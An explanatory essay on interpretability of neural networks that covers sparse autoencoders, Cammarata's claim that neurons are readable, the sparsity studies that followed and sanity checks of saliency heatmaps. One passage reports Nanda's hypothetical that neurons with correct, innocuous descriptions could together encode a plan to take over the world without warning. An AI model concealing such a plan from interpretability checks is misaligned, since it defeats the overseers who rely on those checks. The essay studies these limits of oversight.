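Chris Olah, the first author of "Zoom In", has moved away from neurons but has not given up on readable features. In 2020, after thousands of hours of study, he and his colleagues wrote that neurons, or in some cases other directions, are typically understandable. In the 2022 paper, he and his co-authors said that neurons with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models. A year later, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), including Olah, concluded that the neuron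 is not a natural unit for human understanding and looked for directions instead.

### Undoing the packing

Elhage and colleagues had seen three possible solutions: building networks without superposition, recovering the features from a finished network, or combining the two. Bricken and colleagues, from the same group at Anthropic, tried the first and abandoned it. They trained language models in which very few neurons, or in the extreme case only one, could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons remained polysemantic.

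They explain why with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A to D, occur equally often and never together, and each determines a different next word. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts that word correctly but has to guess among three words in the other three-quarters of cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the second, polysemantic neuron even though nothing overlaps. So a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition, and removing superposition does not guarantee readable neurons.

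This left recovery after training. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here x is a layer's list of activations and b is a constant. Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 that the autoencoder learns, and fᵢ(x), which is never negative, is how strongly that direction is present. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ. With more directions than neurons, many sums give the same x, and the penalty favours those that use few directions.

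In the pentagon, if feature 2 is present alone, the stored point is (0.31, 0.95). Reading each direction separately gives a false 0.31 for feature 1, but sparse decoding finds the exact sum with the smallest total strength, which is correctly feature 2 alone at strength 1. If features 2 and 5 occur together, the point is (0.62, 0). The true sum has a total strength of 2, but feature 1 alone at 0.62 gives the same point. A perfect solver that minimizes total strength would therefore return feature 1, which is absent, and miss the two that are present. Sparse decoding works as long as features rarely occur together, which is also the condition that makes superposition useful to the network.

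Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on eight billion activations to produce lists of 512 to 131,072 directions, and examined one list of 4,096 in detail. They argued that the typical direction on that list was interpretable, and that several directions affected the output in specific ways that no single neuron did.

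### What the autoencoders miss

Researchers call the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reproduce its dark matter. Shi and colleagues collect several measurements of it. Autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 33.5 million directions, reproduced at least 65 per cent of the variation in one middle layer, so as much as a third was missing. Their developers expected the list to remain orders of magnitude short of everything the model represents. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, a group led by Engels fitted a curve to the share that was missing with d directions:

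$$0.186 + 2.708\, d^{-0.317}$$

With 16,384 directions this gives about 31 per cent, and with 64 times as many it gives 22 per cent. The curve never falls below 18.6 per cent, however long the list becomes. That limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes that Engels's group measured, and nobody has derived it from superposition.

The share of variation is also a poor guide to what matters for the output. In one model, the direction with the most variation had no effect on the output beyond the first position in the text, yet an ordinary autoencoder devoted 593 of its directions to it. In another experiment, researchers used an autoencoder's directions to describe how a small model handles grammatical agreement. When they removed the part of the activity that the autoencoder left unexplained from the main path between layers, the model's performance collapsed.

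The features an autoencoder recovers may also differ from the network's own, because the penalty favors low total activation, whether or not the features match. Suppose one feature means "begins with S" and another means "is the word *short*". The second never occurs without the first. Let q be the probability that both are present and r the probability that only the first is. If each has its own direction and a strength of 1, the average penalty is 2q + r. If the direction for "short" also carries the information about the S, the "begins with S" feature can stay inactive on that word. The reconstruction is equally good, and the penalty falls to q + r.

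In an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a direction that otherwise activated on words beginning with S did not activate on "short". A direction specific to that word carried the information about its first letter instead, and switching that direction off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Someone investigating why the model misspelled "short" might find the S direction inactive and wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter.

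It is also unclear whether a correct list of directions exists. For artificial data made up of two clusters, a list of 1,000 directions scored better on the autoencoder's training objective than the best list of two. In GPT-2, a second autoencoder could split each direction found by the first into about four components, though these accounted for only 55 per cent of the directions' variation. However, when an autoencoder was trained twice from different starting weights, 94 per cent of the directions from one run had a close match in the other.

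Some features may span more than one direction. Language models represent the days of the week and the months as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. An autoencoder tends to cover such a shape with many separate directions, each responding to one part of it. Someone who reads the descriptions of these directions one at a time could miss the circle.

### Readable features from untrained networks

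The most awkward result for autoencoders comes from networks with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and made versions whose weights were random numbers with the same average and spread. They trained autoencoders on both sets of models and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature, then judged from the description alone which marked words really activated it.

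In many settings, the features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random numbers in place of words, with new numbers each time a word occurred, and the scores stayed near chance. The autoencoder can evidently find describable features even in a network that has learned nothing, but only if the input is consistent.

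The likely reason is that text contains rare, recognisable items, and a random network passes them on. A feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, whatever the network does with it. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words, or pieces of words, activated each feature. In random networks, the number was typically one or a few at every depth. In trained networks, it grew in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. Training therefore changes the features, but the description scores don't reflect the change.

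The similarity has limits, since the random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably lower and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference for one-layer models. Shi and colleagues describe a related control in which researchers left the language model unchanged and kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. That autoencoder scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. So being able to describe a feature is weak evidence that the network uses it, and explaining an error requires features that the network uses.

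### A limit of method or of principle

These failures can be read as limits of today's tools rather than facts about the networks, a distinction Shi and colleagues draw in their review of the failures. In the example of the silent S direction, the two features are at right angles, so there is no superposition to undo, and the penalty causes the failure. Shi and colleagues also describe a 2025 list of open problems in interpretability by Sharkey and colleagues, which includes the limitations of this kind of feature-finding among the problems with the field's methods.

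Several results support the reply. Researchers trained autoencoders on a model that had learned chess from records of games, and scored them on how well individual features tracked facts about the board. The best scored 0.48. Simple linear classifiers trained to detect specific facts scored 0.98 on the same activations, so the autoencoders had missed easily readable information. In a test with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, two common types of autoencoder reproduced 67 per cent of the variation but came close to only three of the directions. A third type found 99.9 per cent of the directions. A simple linear formula can also predict part of the dark matter from the activations, so dark matter is not pure noise.

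Explanations can also be shorter when they use autoencoder features instead of neurons. In a small Pythia model, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's behaviour on grammatical agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. However, the researchers interpreted only a smaller set of features, which accounted for much less of the behaviour.

Even with superposition, an error can have a short explanation. When the pentagon network outputs feature 1 in its absence, the reason is that features 2 and 5 were both present and their directions add up to a weaker copy of feature 1. The network's later steps can't distinguish this sum from a weak feature 1 any better than an outside observer can. Only someone who sees the two stored numbers without knowing the five directions is unable to give this explanation. In Humphreys's terms, such a network is opaque to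 a person at a given time, but the person's nature doesn't make it impossible to learn the missing elements.

Overlapping directions are not enough to make a network opaque in principle. Single outputs would also have to depend on too many features for a person to follow, on features that no human concept fits even approximately, or on structure that does not divide into features at all. The circles, and the dark matter that ever longer feature lists still leave unexplained, hint at the last possibility but do not prove it. A circle of weekdays is easy to understand once someone has found it, and a better method may shrink the unexplained remainder. The reply also has a gap. The chess classifiers succeeded because people already knew the rules and could say what to look for. Nobody has a similar list of concepts to look for in how GoogLeNet recognizes a gibbon, and success on known concepts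 does not show that unknown ones can be put into words.

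## The case that networks can be read

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern networks do one job that a person can describe. He withdraws the description of neuron 4e:55 that he and his co-authors first gave, and argues that they misread their best-known examples. He had also started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL, so the essay revises two of his own earlier conclusions. If he is right, an engineer who wants to explain a wrong label can start from the neurons and may not need an autoencoder.

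Cammarata describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis. His employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has since held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership. Goodfire therefore gains if people believe networks are readable, which is a reason to look closely at how its researchers measured readability.

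### The cat-and-car neuron, seen again

Cammarata had looked hundreds of times at the pictures that activate neuron 4e:55 before he asked what one thing they might all show. Within seconds he answered that it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car comes to a point when seen at an angle. Pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata's estimate that the network has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

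The pool table is better evidence for the "V shape" explanation than the cats and cars are. Any two groups of pictures have something in common, and people who look for a pattern tend to find one, as Bolukbasi's group showed with random directions in BERT. But "V shape" also predicts how the neuron will respond to objects, such as the pool table, that nobody had in mind when they called it a cat-and-car neuron.

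But the neuron can't be responding only to the shape, because the computer-made pictures in "Zoom In" also contained a cat's eyes and whiskers. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. With this new description, the engineer can name a property of the picture, but she still can't tell from the neuron's activation alone whether the network detected a cat or a car.

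"Zoom In" had a second example, a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah found it in 2019 and thought it was superposition, with the network storing the car in a combination of neurons from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. This weakens the evidence from a real image network. Training still demonstrably produces superposition in the toy models, but Cammarata's account raises the question of how closely real networks resemble them.

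### Neurons that branch

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from detecting one thing to detecting a related thing, and from there to another. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". Each step is reasonable, although the final phrase doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least readable neurons he could find. He reports that they also extended to related things.

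If neurons branch, one known use of a neuron suggests where someone investigating an error should look for the others. Superposition gives no such hint, because a network that packs unrelated features together could have packed them in many other ways almost equally well. In an example that thezvi quotes, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on strings in Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, both turned out to be related to "pr".

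The idea's weakness is that a long enough chain of resemblances can connect almost anything. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata replies that what counts as one thing matters little compared with why things share a neuron.

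That answer is reasonable if the question is how networks learn, but it is less helpful for explaining a particular error. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer about home repairs and the "iy" neuron is highly active. Someone who knows the full history of how that neuron developed during training still has to find out whether the spelling or the phrase activated it.

The account also needs evidence from training. Bricken and colleagues' example of a neuron that responds to A and B shows that mixing two features can lower the loss even if they are unrelated, and in that example any other pair would have worked equally well. Cammarata's claim implies that real networks nearly always mix features that are already similar. Tracking many randomly chosen neurons during training would test this better than tracking a few striking ones.

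### A repaired image network

When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to them. He now blames the weak tools of the time and the network's design, which made the later layers overflow. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with newer design changes that help deep layers learn, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

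Cammarata trained versions of this network across a 300-fold range of sizes and describes all of them as broadly readable. A single neuron covers many kinds of car in the small versions, while different neurons respond to particular kinds in the large ones. This is unexpected given the toy models, where a shortage of room made the network store five rare features in two dimensions. The difference may be that the toy features occurred independently, so the network had no broader category to merge them into. Types of car share wheels, windows and settings, so a network loses comparatively little by merging them into "car".

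Cammarata both designed these networks and judged their neurons, but he has put one of the networks online for others to browse. A larger limitation for the panda case is that the 99 to 100 per cent figure applies to the improved design. GoogLeNet uses the original design, which still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it.

Neurons may not always be the right place to look. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the most important neurons in AlexNet, an even older network, with its most important principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete explanations, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Cammarata's claim about newer designs could still be true, but it would not apply to every network whose errors someone wants to explain.

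### What "90 per cent of neuron poles" means

The essay's most quoted figure comes from Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Its neurons differ from those in GoogLeNet, which are either active or at zero. Each of them computes two weighted sums and multiplies them, after putting the first through a smooth function called SiLU:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g^\top x)\cdot(u^\top x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

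Here x is the list of numbers that reaches the layer, and g and u are two lists of weights. The first factor acts as a gate. SiLU leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If the gate sum is 4, for example, SiLU turns it into 3.93. Multiplying that by a second sum of 2 gives an activation of 7.86, and a second sum of −2 gives −7.86.

The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of output weights, d, and passes on the result. A negative activation therefore adds the opposite of what a positive one adds, and the two signs, called poles, can have unrelated uses.

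*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another open model, that promotes the word "John" through its negative pole. It does so both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. Someone who looked only at the inputs would call the neuron polysemantic, but it promotes the same word in both cases.

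In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with smaller, related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. These figures count poles, and each neuron has two. If the poles were independent, both would have one main job in about 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and many of those neurons would have two jobs, one per pole.

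The percentages also depend on how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. When Cammarata counts only strong activations, he puts the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97 per cent, though his samples are small. His tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. One of them analysed only the preceding text, so it listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron when the neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word.

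thezvi warns that the audit's 90 per cent is not directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that the OpenAI project found interpretable in 2023 by its most generous measure, although many readers compare the two. The studies used different models and different measures. In 2023, GPT-4 had to predict a neuron's activations from a description, whereas the audit counts main jobs.

A closer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now judges that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have just one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. The margin of error is only about four percentage points either way. The network has not changed since 2023, so the whole increase must come from better tools and a different standard, but the two percentages do not show how much comes from each.

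### Descriptions put to the test

Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Three weeks later, Goodfire published measurements of another open language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper answers the complaint about missing evidence, but it is not an independent check because Cammarata is one of its five authors.

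Their model is a mixture of experts, which means its layers of neurons are divided into many blocks, called experts. A component called the router picks a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a shared expert is always active. To find out how many neurons matter at once, Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts for each token, or 7.8 per cent, and set the others to zero. They left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent.

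A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss started at 2.0, a 2.9 per cent rise would bring it to 2.058. The typical probability of the right token would then fall slightly, from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent.

But an average can hide large effects on a few tokens, and the network's errors may be among them. If the whole 0.058 rise in average loss fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on each of those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the probability of the right token would shrink by a factor of about 330. So the result supports the claim that strongly active neurons account for most of the network's performance on ordinary text, but an investigator explaining a specific error still has to check that the discarded activity did not cause it.

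Tigges and colleagues next asked what each neuron does in the computations it belongs to. They traced which earlier neurons caused a given activation and how it affected later ones, then grouped similar cases into what they call modes. Most neurons have a single mode, or one whose effect far outweighs the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The method partly meets Nanda's complaint, because it groups cases by what the neuron's activity causes rather than by a person's judgement of what belongs together. The researchers still had to decide how similar cases must be to share a mode, and they say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

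They also compared neurons with random directions, a control that had cast doubt on many earlier descriptions. A random direction mixes the activity of many neurons, so if each neuron has a few roles of its own, a random direction should have many more. If it had equally few, the small number would come from the text or the method of grouping, not from the neuron. The comparison is just as important for scores based on descriptions, because Heap and colleagues obtained good scores from networks that had learned nothing.

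To produce the descriptions, Tigges and colleagues used AI agents that ran experiments on each neuron and summed it up in words. A separate model, the judge, then received only the description and had to use it. The researchers ran several tests:

- In the detection test, the judge said whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
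- In the simulation test, the judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron was strongly active. The researchers removed the neuron, put the predicted values in its place and measured how much of the damage this repaired. It repaired 73 per cent of what was repairable.
- In the synthesis test, a model wrote new text to activate the neuron. That text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

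The detection score overstates how well the judge would do in practice. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of a hundred, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but it would also flag 495 of the other 9,900. The neuron would fire in about 16 per cent of the flagged passages. Random text is also easy to tell apart from the passages in which a neuron fires. For the Colorado neuron, passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a much better test of whether the description was too broad or too narrow.

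Simulation is a harder test, because the predicted values have to work inside the network. If removing a neuron did ten units of damage and eight were repairable, a score of 73 per cent would mean that the description recovered 5.8 of those eight units. Unlike the scoring in OpenAI's 2023 project, this test intervenes in the network. However, it applies only where the neuron is strongly active, which is also where Tigges and colleagues find descriptions most precise.

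Researchers outside Goodfire have reached compatible results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons provide as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features do. That seems to conflict with the result from the small Pythia model, where about 100 autoencoder features accounted for more than 1,500 neurons did, so the outcome may depend on the model and how the neurons are selected. Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a research programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

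This last measure is more lenient than it may appear, because a neuron can promote one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another without ever promoting both together. But it is the right measure for explaining a single wrong answer, since an investigator needs to know only what the neuron added in that case.

### Larger models use more neurons at once

All the sparsity figures in the companion paper come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published by inneratom-ai on 28 November 2026, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Seventeen were dense, meaning every token passes through all the neurons, and six were mixtures of experts. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9 per cent, which was Goodfire's figure.

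In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
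| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Both sides can use these results. The falling share fits Cammarata's view that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. The rising number means a complete account of one token gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it is readable.

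inneratom-ai also recounted Goodfire's own model. With the shared expert included, the companion paper's method keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons, where the published figure for the chosen experts was 7.8. Ranking all the active neurons together is more economical and needs 12 per cent for the same loss. The model is still sparse on this count, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

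Neurons can also look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons in the experts seemed to respond to unusually few kinds of token, but only among the tokens that the router had sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. This may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested it there. The study also does not test the 90 per cent claim, because it counts neurons without describing them.

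### Combinations

According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's can both be true. A person may know what nine out of ten poles respond to and still understand almost nothing about how they work together, just as someone can understand most of the words in a legal contract without knowing what it obliges anyone to do.

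According to Hindustan Times, Nanda said that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The description "pointed objects" would be correct but give no warning of the plan. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token form about 41 billion pairs, so nobody can check the combinations one by one.

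Most of those pairs probably don't matter. Neurons in the same layer add their outputs together, and a pair has a special effect only if some later part of the network responds to both at once. If that part is a neuron, a person can in principle read it too. This is roughly why Cammarata hopes that understanding the whole network will be easier than expected. thezvi quotes him comparing the task to a crossword, in which each answer limits the others. He calls it highly speculative that this might be most of what interpretability needs. According to *Media Monitor*, he has also acknowledged that some readers took his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

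Some of the later parts are not neurons. Language models also contain attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and all layers read from and write to a running total called the residual stream. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects each of these to need its own tool. A list of readable neurons would therefore show what the network computed at many points, but not how attention had combined information from the relevant words.

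### One readable neuron and one wrong answer

Suppose someone asks a language model who wrote the third Gospel, and it answers "John" when the answer is Luke. The investigator finds that a neuron like the one in Llama was strongly active. Its direct effect on the score of a word is

$$\text{effect} = a\,(d^\top t)$$

where a is the activation, d is the neuron's list of output weights and t is the list of weights by which the model computes that word's score. With invented numbers, let a be −6 and let dᵀt be −0.5 for "John". The neuron then adds 3 to the score for "John". If dᵀt is −0.4 for "Luke", it adds 2.4 to that score as well, and contributes only 0.6 to the difference that decides between the two.

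Because the neuron is readable, the investigator can say that the model was promoting "John" and predict other questions on which the same neuron might cause an error, such as who wrote the second Gospel. She can also set the neuron's activation to zero and see whether the model then answers "Luke".

The neuron's name does not explain why it was so active on a question about the third Gospel, or why whatever should have promoted "Luke" was too weak. To find out, she would have to trace the computation back through earlier neurons and attention layers. One neuron is also unlikely to be the whole cause. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. An explanation of the wrong Gospel might then be a long list of small contributions, each with a sensible name, and someone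 would have to establish which of them made the difference.

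## The case against explaining opaque models after the fact

People usually try to explain a neural network's error with post hoc methods, which leave the network unchanged and score each part of the input by how much it mattered to the output. These methods work on almost any model and produce a picture or short list that a layperson can read, but the explanation may be plausible and still false. Some critics therefore want to replace opaque models with ones people can understand, while others would stop demanding explanations and rely on testing.

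### How the methods score an input

The simplest heatmap shows how steeply the score S for a class changes with each input value x:

$$E(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used slopes of this kind to attack GoogLeNet. A heatmap displays them as a picture in which the pixels with the steepest slopes stand out. Raw slopes tend to look noisy, so researchers have proposed many variants, and Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe the common ones:

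- Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated gradients starts from a baseline picture, usually a black one, and averages the slopes along a straight line from there to the real picture. It then multiplies each average by the distance that the pixel's value has moved.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of the picture.
- Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network and sets negative slopes to zero at every ReLU.
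- Grad-CAM takes the slopes at the last convolutional layer, which still keeps track of positions in the picture, and produces a coarse map of regions.

Two other popular methods need only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are the explanation. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The method starts from a baseline and adds the real input values one at a time. It records how much the output changes when each value is added, then averages over every possible order. A picture has far too many orders to go through, so SHAP, the usual software, blanks out groups of pixels and estimates the average.

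### One known function, several answers

These methods can disagree even when nothing about the model is hidden. Take a single neuron with two inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −1:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1)$$

For the inputs (2, 1), the output is 2. Near this point, the output rises by 1 per unit increase in either input, so the gradient gives both inputs a score of 1.

Another natural test is to remove an input by setting it to zero. Without x₁, the output is max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0, a fall of 2. Without x₂, it is max(0, 2 + 0 − 1) = 1, a fall of 1. By this test, x₁ is twice as important as x₂. The two falls add up to 3, more than the original output of 2, because part of that output needs both inputs and is counted in both falls.

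Shapley values avoid the double counting by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can be added. If x₁ is added first, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x₂ then raises it to 2, so each input contributes 1. If x₂ is added first, the output stays at 0, and x₁ then raises it to 2, so x₂ contributes 0 and x₁ contributes 2. The averages are 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, which add up to the output of 2.

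| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, copies with very little noise | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, copies with noise of typical size 2 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Removal (set to zero) | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

All of these numbers are correct. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to one input, removal measures the effect of a large one, and Shapley values divide the difference from a baseline among the inputs. The last row shows how much the scores depend on the baseline. When the baseline is (1, 1), x₂ gets a score of zero because its baseline value equals its real value, even though changing it would change the output.

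A reader who sees that x₂ scores 0.5 therefore can't tell what would happen if x₂ changed, unless she also knows the method and its settings. She could look at this neuron's formula instead, but GoogLeNet has no readable formula, so researchers have had to find indirect ways of testing the scores.

### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo and colleagues based two tests on this idea. In one, they took Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and replaced its trained weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting from the output. After each step they compared the new heatmap with the original. They ran the same test on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

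The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation and a method that combines it with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed the same however many layers had random weights. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The correlation between their old and new scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, if the comparison included plus and minus signs, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomization.

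In their other test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised these labels with more than 95 per cent accuracy but did no better than guessing on new pictures. The gradient maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit as evidence for the label, although the network had learned no connection between the shapes of digits and their names.

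The paper explains how a heatmap can look sensible without depending on what the network has learned. The method called gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by the slope at that pixel. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the black background has the value zero, so the method leaves it blank and draws the digit even if the slopes are random. Edges can also appear in a heatmap whatever the network has learned. In a network with one convolutional layer, the slope at a pixel depends on which neurons around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout an even patch of sky but changes along the outline of a bird, so the outline shows up in the map. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no network, produces pictures very similar to some of the heatmaps.

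*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome depends on the pictures. If a picture contains a single object, a good map of a trained network and a poor map of a random one may both outline it. The paper uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check, as did the plain gradient.

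The two results are compatible. Guided backpropagation can apparently show which of two separate objects a network is using, but on an ordinary photograph it can produce the same outline for a network that has learned nothing. People usually ask about errors on ordinary photographs, where the outline by itself is not evidence of what the network is using.

### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

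Many errors happen because a network has learned a shortcut, like the one in the story of the tanks and the weather. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether post hoc methods reveal such shortcuts to someone who doesn't know what to look for. In their example, an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, but she hasn't been told that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture.

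The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves so that they would know the right answer in advance. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to all the training pictures of a single class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures switched more than 85 per cent of them to that class, and as sound if the figure stayed below 10 per cent for every cue and class.

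They then gave pictures containing the tag to both kinds of network and compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag. On their scale of visual similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. Two random pictures score well below 0.1.

| Pictures | Method | Faulty network, which uses the tag | Sound network, which ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
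| Hand X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For the dogs, the sound network's gradient map resembled the ideal map slightly more than the faulty network's did. The tag may stand out in either case because it has sharp edges. An engineer who saw the tag marked would have good reason to check whether the network was using it, but not to conclude that it was. None of the heatmap methods worked reliably for the blurred background.

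The engineer may not have a picture with the tag in it, so Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps of faulty and sound networks on pictures without any cue. For the gradient, the maps differed, with a weak similarity of between 0.32 and 0.42. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the methods would not alert her. The score itself doesn't support this conclusion, but it is reasonable because she has only one network and can't make the comparison. A difference between two maps also wouldn't point to a tag that is missing from the pictures.

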